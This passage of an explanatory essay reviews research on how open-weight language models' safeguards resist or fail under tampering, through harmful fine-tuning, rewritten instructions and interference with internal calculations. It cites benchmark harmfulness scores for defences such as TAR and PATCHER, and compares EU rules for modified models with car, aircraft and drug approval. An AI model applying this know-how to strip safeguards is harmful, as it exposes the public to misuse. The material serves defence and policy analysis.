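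The method suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It would do little against harassment or fraud, because writing a threatening letter takes mostly the same abilities as writing a friendly one. The developer also has to filter before training, so the method can't repair an existing model.

Removing only part of the material may achieve very little. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI roughly halved several collections of biology texts before training gpt-oss-120b. The finished model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. A model can presumably learn much of the same biology from the half that remains.

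### Comparing the defences

Until recently it was hard to tell which defence was best, because each research group used its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) applies the same tests to every model. It cites a review which found that developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other researchers could confirm resistance to only several hundred.

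The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama with added defences. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 variations. They discarded any variation that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the rest. This comes close to the definition of *C*(*w*), since they were looking for the most harmful attack that leaves the model useful.

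Scores for answers to harmful requests ranged from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored 0.86 to 0.90. Greater size didn't help in a smaller experiment, where a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 under an attack that had brought the 8-billion version to 0.83.

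TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. CRL kept the model's ordinary abilities and made harmless fine-tuning somewhat less damaging, but it gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

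Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four barely changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks on the two models already trained to follow instructions. Two others nearly destroyed the ordinary abilities of the Llama models without making them safe. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences worked better against a much weaker attack. After careful adjustment, one called Booster reduced the harmfulness of an attacked model from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped another model much less. Such a defence might still be useful to companies that accidentally include a few harmful examples in their fine-tuning data, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to remove the safeguards.

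TamperBench mainly measures whether a model refuses, so its results aren't evidence against the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which is meant to keep a model from learning harmful knowledge. TAR was also better at suppressing knowledge than at protecting refusals.

### Measuring the whole attack

A test at the end of an attack can't distinguish a safeguard that failed after 50 steps from one that failed after 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore tested eleven models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At each point they multiplied two numbers:

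resistance(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps so far. Safety is the share of questions on dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They combined the values over the whole attack into a single score.

Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering. The best of the three defended Llama models scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama model. The best defended model used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. The TAR model came last with 0.145.

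The small differences in this ranking mean little because each test had only 100 questions, which gives a result of 50% a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The undefended Llama was also a slightly newer model than the defended ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence.

TAR came last partly because TamperTest's score counts an attacked model's loss of capability against the defence. The TAR model kept a safety value of 0.917 over the attack, but its capability was only 0.144. Tamirisa and colleagues consider such a loss acceptable because it is up to the attacker to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They have a point, since a ruined model isn't much use to a criminal. The more serious objection is TamperBench's finding that the TAR model had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it.

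### Longer simulated attacks

TAR's simulated attacks are much shorter than real ones because the computer has to run a new one for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a way to make longer ones affordable. The method, PATCHER, runs a simulated attack of several hundred steps and records the total change to the weights, *d*. It then uses the same *d* for up to 1,000 updates, which minimise

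*α* × *L*(*w* + *d*) + (1 − *α*) × *L*(*w*)

*L* is the model's error on a set of safe answers to harmful requests, and *α* is usually one half. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack, and the second trains it to answer safely before the attack. The process then repeats with a new simulated attack on the updated model.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested a model with 1.5 billion weights on three sets of harmful requests. After an attack, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 56%, 39% and 59% of the requests in the three sets, compared with 18%, 18% and 27% with PATCHER. The model could still learn mathematics from later fine-tuning about as well as before.

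These figures are for attacks that used the same kind of harmful examples as the simulated attacks. With the least familiar examples, PATCHER reduced the first share only from 76% to 71%. It also became less effective as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the simulated attacks helped, but the gains shrank after about 300 steps.

PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when two sets of chips shared the work. A developer could easily accept the extra time if the protection lasted. But PATCHER's inventors ran these tests themselves, and the results reported for TAR and RepNoise looked much weaker once other researchers tried to repeat them.

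### Changes that need no training

Someone who runs a model on their own computer may not need to fine-tune it to get harmful answers. They can instead change its instructions or interfere with its internal calculations while it runs, which usually takes fewer resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested both methods on three open-weight models, two of which had safeguards that their developers built in during training. Harmful answers increased substantially, even in models with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also reports that simple attacks defeat such defences.

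In TamperBench, interfering with the internal calculations of models with 7 or 8 billion weights did less damage than harmful fine-tuning. PATCHER also gave some protection against attacks that changed only the request. It cut the success rate of one from 54% to 15%, but another such attack still worked more than half the time.

The attacker's cost, *C*, is the cost of the cheapest method that works. If a safeguard withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but fails when someone rewrites the instructions, *C* is the cost of rewriting the instructions. The number of steps a safeguard withstands is therefore only an upper limit on its strength unless the developer has also tested the cheaper methods.

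### Testing the worst case before release

No safeguard in the weights reliably survives tampering, so a developer can assume that someone will remove it, and can test what the model could do without it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), which presents software for testing models with their safeguards removed, found no public sign that the leading developers of open-weight models were running such tests thoroughly. A month later, OpenAI published one for gpt-oss.

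Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then used OpenAI's training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

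They compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. In cybersecurity it was weaker than o3.

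The researchers also compared it with existing open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them did about as well as the released gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned the competing models for dangerous tasks. But comparing each release with existing models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable even though the total risk grows considerably. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level prevents this, provided the developer doesn't raise the limit when a model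 reaches it.

The budget makes this test more informative than most claims of tamper resistance because readers can judge whether the assumed attacker is realistic. But the test reflects only what attackers could do when it was run. Later attackers may have better training methods and search tools, and more help from other AI models, while the published weights stay the same.

### Sampling cars and sampling attacks

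When an authority tests a few cars of a type, the untested cars might still differ from them. Copies of a weight file are identical, so a test of one copy applies to every unmodified copy. Testers of AI models have to sample attacks instead, which is much harder than sampling cars.

If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen cars for a defect and finds none, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the cars have it. 300 failed attacks on a model don't support a similar conclusion, because the testers didn't draw them at random from everything an attacker might do, and a real attacker will look for attacks the testers missed.

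Repeating the developer's tests exactly, as Italy requires for some of a carmaker's security tests, can miss weaknesses. Qi and colleagues reproduced RepNoise's published results when they left the examples in the original order, and found its weakness only after they changed the order. An outside tester therefore needs the freedom to vary an attack as well as access to the developer's code.

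## When a modified car or model needs new approval

A safety test of a published AI model applies to every unmodified copy, but anyone who fine-tunes a copy creates a model that nobody has tested. Approved cars raise the same problem when a company changes the design. Authorities can't repeat the assessment after every small change, so the law has to define which changes require a new one. For vehicles, this depends mostly on what the change affects, while for AI models in the EU it depends mainly on how much computing the change took.

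### Changes to an approved design

Under paragraph 8 of UN Regulation 155, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the authority that approved a vehicle type must be notified of any modification that affects the type's cybersecurity performance or the documents supporting its approval. The authority may decide that the existing approval still holds, or it may assess the change and, where relevant, require a new test report. If it extends the approval, it numbers the extension and informs the other countries that apply the regulation.

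If a carmaker replaces the unit that connects a car to the mobile network with one that runs different software, the authority needs to know, because the new unit may have different weaknesses even if the carmaker considers it more secure. New seat fabric needs no notice under this regulation. For changes between these extremes, the carmaker first judges whether to notify the authority, since the authority can't assess changes it doesn't know about.

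An approval can also come up for review even if nobody has changed the car. If a manufacturer's cyber security management system (CSMS) certificate expires or an authority withdraws it, this counts as a modification of every approval that depended on it.

### Vans that become ambulances

Many vans go from the factory to a second company, which converts them into ambulances, campers or mobile workshops. In 2026 the UN task force on cybersecurity and software updates drafted guidance on these "transformed vehicles". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the April draft presumes that a transformation requires new approval unless the converter supplies clear evidence that the original approval remains valid. The converter must describe what the new equipment does, how it connects to the vehicle and which software has changed, and show that it followed the original manufacturer's instructions.

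Under the draft, a change is relevant to cybersecurity if it adds electrical or electronic systems, connects something to an inappropriate interface, or alters the protection of the wiring, though the authority makes the final decision. The size and cost of the work don't matter. A converter could replace a van's whole rear body without affecting its cybersecurity, while a cheap wireless device on the internal network might give an attacker a route to the brakes.

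Almost every conversion adds something electrical, so the task force also proposed two exemptions from further assessment. They would cover:

- equipment that poses a negligible cybersecurity risk in itself, if it connects only through an approved interface and its installation doesn't interfere with the CSMS;
- standard household, business or industrial equipment that takes only power from the vehicle, if nobody has modified it and it meets the regional and national cybersecurity rules that apply to it.

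The manufacturer would still have to list the exempt equipment in its application.

In an ambulance, an ordinary medicine refrigerator would probably qualify for the second exemption. Simple warning lights might qualify for the first if they used a connection that the van's maker provides for them. A dispatch terminal that reads the van's speed from the internal network and transmits it over a mobile connection would probably qualify for neither. This division is sensible because a refrigerator that shares only a power supply with the van can't send the van commands, however complicated its software is.

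Under the UK's plan, components would be approved separately, and installing them in a vehicle would require a further approval. Japan asked whether anyone would still need to assess the risks to the whole vehicle after installation. The question matters because two devices that are secure on their own can be insecure together, for example if one passes on commands that the other accepts without checking.

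Another UN group is drafting rules for converting existing vehicles to electric or hydrogen power. In March 2026 it separately discussed how to treat very old vehicles, older ones without cybersecurity provisions, and modern ones that comply with Regulation 155. Checking whether a conversion preserves the original cybersecurity approval doesn't work for older vehicles that never had one.

### Changes by owners

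These requirements cover companies that need approval for a design. A private owner who reprograms a car doesn't seek a new type approval, and Regulation 155 leaves the rules on replacement parts to other laws.

US safety law has a similar gap. Section 30122 of title 49 of the US Code prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment that a vehicle needs to meet a federal safety standard. The list doesn't include private owners. Under this section, a garage normally can't disable a customer's airbag but the customer can, although state law might still prohibit it. The Clean Air Act is stricter, because its ban on removing emission controls applies to everyone.

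A rule like section 30122 would be fairly easy to write for AI. It could prohibit companies from selling a model after knowingly removing its safeguards, without restricting modification for private use. That would reduce the number of dangerous services on sale, but it would not stop people from removing safeguards to misuse a model themselves.

### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU doesn't require approval before an AI model is released. When someone modifies a model, the legal question is whether they have become a "provider", the AI Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act doesn't specify which modifications create a new model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025.

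According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the guidelines treat a modifier as the provider only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this test easier to apply, the Commission added an indicative threshold, which is met if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

The threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer. If the original developer continues the training, the result is legally still the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The developer is still regulated, because it already has a provider's duties.

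Many developers don't publish how much computing they used for training, so a modifier may not know the figure for the original model. The guidelines include fallback values for modifiers who can't find or estimate it. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives these values as a third of 10²³ calculations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is among the most advanced.

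According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only the modification, including the changes and the new training data. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The AI Act has a separate trigger for AI systems, meaning products built around a model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes "high-risk" may become its new provider. For example, a company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on a provider's duties without fine-tuning the model. This trigger depends on the system's purpose, which CERRE considers harder to determine for general-purpose AI. It wouldn't normally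 cover a person who removes a model's refusals for private use.

### How much fine-tuning the threshold allows

For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Suppose the model has 70 billion weights and someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals. By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, this takes about

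6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations

The threshold is about 800,000 times the computation used in the fine-tuning. One high-end AI chip, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, would finish the fine-tuning in about three hours but would need more than 260 years to reach the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 million.

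The threshold would also miss tampering that is much more determined. The longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training, and would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach the one-third threshold.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a better guide to new abilities than to lost safeguards. Adding a large new ability often takes a lot of further training. But a model that refuses to help with something often already has the ability to do it, so the modifier only has to change how it responds, just as removing a truck's filter takes far less work than building its engine.

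Even for new abilities, the amount of computing used is an imperfect guide. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a finished model. Most of the techniques raised test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while staying well below the threshold. Some improvements, such as a program that helps the model plan long tasks, may require no training. A developer could also deliberately stop training just short of the threshold.

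### Whether the wider test could still apply

The one-third threshold is only indicative. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that each case will always need its own assessment. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if the work took little computing. The test supports this because it lists systemic risk separately from capabilities. However, the AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, and removing refusals leaves those mostly unchanged. The FAQ also states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing. A small developer who relied on that statement would have a good defence.

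The argument would probably be strongest against a company that knowingly sold a dangerous version of a leading model. Even then, winning might not achieve much, because requiring the company to document that it removed a safeguard doesn't restore the safeguard.

### The case for a high threshold

The Commission had good reasons to leave most modifications alone. A spokesperson told the technology news site *The Stack* that many European businesses modify existing models and shouldn't face all of a provider's duties for a small change (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*).

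There are also very many modified models. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. If an authority spent two working days on each of 100,000 modified models, it would need about 900 people for a year. Most of them would be checking harmless models, such as one that a law firm had trained on its own contracts.

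Compliance costs also burden small companies most, and some would ignore the rules if they thought nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". This scarcity is weak evidence that such models are safe, because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a modification, but it does make a large new bureaucracy harder to justify.

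These are good reasons to exempt most modifications, but not to base the exemption only on how much computing a modification uses. A rule could exempt the law firm and still cover a company that deliberately removes the refusals from a dangerous model and sells the result.

### Who should have the duty

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three approaches. The first is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model or report incidents. An authority could then act against the person who made a dangerous change. But many modifiers know little about how the original developer built the model, and there may be too few experts to do good safety assessments for all of them.

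The second approach puts the duty on the original developer. The developer could have to test what modifications might do, check who wants to make them, and cut off customers who remove safeguards. It might also have to block or further check fine-tuning that exceeds a set limit, such as 10% of the computing used to train the original model. Original developers usually have more money and expertise than those who modify their models. However, many of these measures are impractical once a developer has published the weights, and a developer that fears penalties may prohibit useful modifications along with dangerous ones.

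A government could also rely on voluntary guidance and the ordinary law of negligence, which would take little new legislation. But a victim who sued would have to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult for an outsider. Compensation also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and say any rules for original developers should require them to address modification. They would regulate downstream developers only if serious risks remained. The scheme they sketch would apply only to modifications of models the law already regulates. Developers would have to register if they intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had another reason to believe that their change could create an unacceptable risk. They would also have to show either that the risk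 was acceptable or that new protections had reduced it.

The table compares this scheme with the EU's threshold for four changes to a regulated model.

| Change | One-third threshold | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist deliberately trains away the refusals | Not covered | Covered |
| A clinic fine-tunes the model on patient records and unknowingly weakens its refusals | Not covered | Covered only if the clinic has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk |
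| A law firm trains the model on legal texts, using 40% of the original computing | Covered | Covered only if the firm has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk |
| A company adds a program that makes the model much better at attacking computer networks, without further training | Not covered | Probably covered |

The scheme targets dangerous changes much better than the threshold does, but its weakness is that it depends on what the modifier knows. A clinic that never tests its model has no reason to suspect a problem, while a more careful clinic that finds one takes on new duties. The original developer could reduce this weakness by supplying a safety test that is easy to run, as Williams and colleagues recommend in their voluntary guidance.

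They also suggest an exemption for models that the original developer has shown cannot pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. A developer might offer evidence like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. One such test could spare thousands of modifiers from assessing the same risk, but the exemption should expire if better fine-tuning methods make the evidence out of date.

### The comparison with aircraft

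Williams and colleagues draw on aviation, where a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. A company that designs winglets, upturned wing tips that save fuel, for an existing airliner must test how they affect the performance and safety of the whole aircraft, because even a well-made part can make a safe aircraft unsafe. Minor changes get less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may require a new type certificate.

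The main lesson for AI is to test the modified model as a whole. This matters even more for a model than for an aircraft. An engineer can usually work out which parts of the structure a winglet will strain, but fine-tuning a model on a harmless subject can weaken its refusals on an unrelated one.

For the same reason, it is hard to know in advance which changes to a model are minor. In aviation, a change is minor if it doesn't appreciably affect properties such as weight, balance and structural strength, which engineers can often calculate before the aircraft flies. But someone who modifies a model may have to test it to find out whether it needs further testing. An inexpensive automatic test could come first. If the modified model refused nearly as many dangerous requests as the original and had gained no dangerous abilities, the modifier could stop there.

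A supplemental certificate also requires an original certificate, which AI models in the EU don't have. An airline needs the certificates to operate the aircraft commercially, whereas anyone who has a modified model can run it without permission.

### Doubts about approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether governments could approve advanced AI models the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The FDA requires a company to test a new drug and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The paper argues that this works partly because the regulator can identify the product, observe the tests and detect unapproved sales. All three are harder with modified AI models.

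A drug is a particular molecule, so reports from thousands of patients can be combined to estimate its risks. With AI models, fine-tuning and added software make it unclear what counts as a new product. A report of harm from one modified version may be of little use in estimating the risks of another. The regulator might have all the test results for the original model but never see the modified version that people use.

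One advantage of a high computing threshold is that modifications above it are easier to detect. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the largest training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice them. An authority could probably detect a modification that used 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. But three hours of fine-tuning on one chip would look like any other small job to a supplier, and no supplier could see it if it ran on a private computer.

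Someone also has to enforce the rules after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. If a well-established regulator has trouble holding known companies to their commitments, an AI authority would have far more trouble following up with thousands of modifiers.

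Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They describe how US drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, but didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. Governments could likewise begin with registration and incident reports for modified AI models, and use what they learn to decide which changes need an assessment. People who remove safeguards to cause harm would be the least likely to register, so the early data would mostly cover models modified by others.
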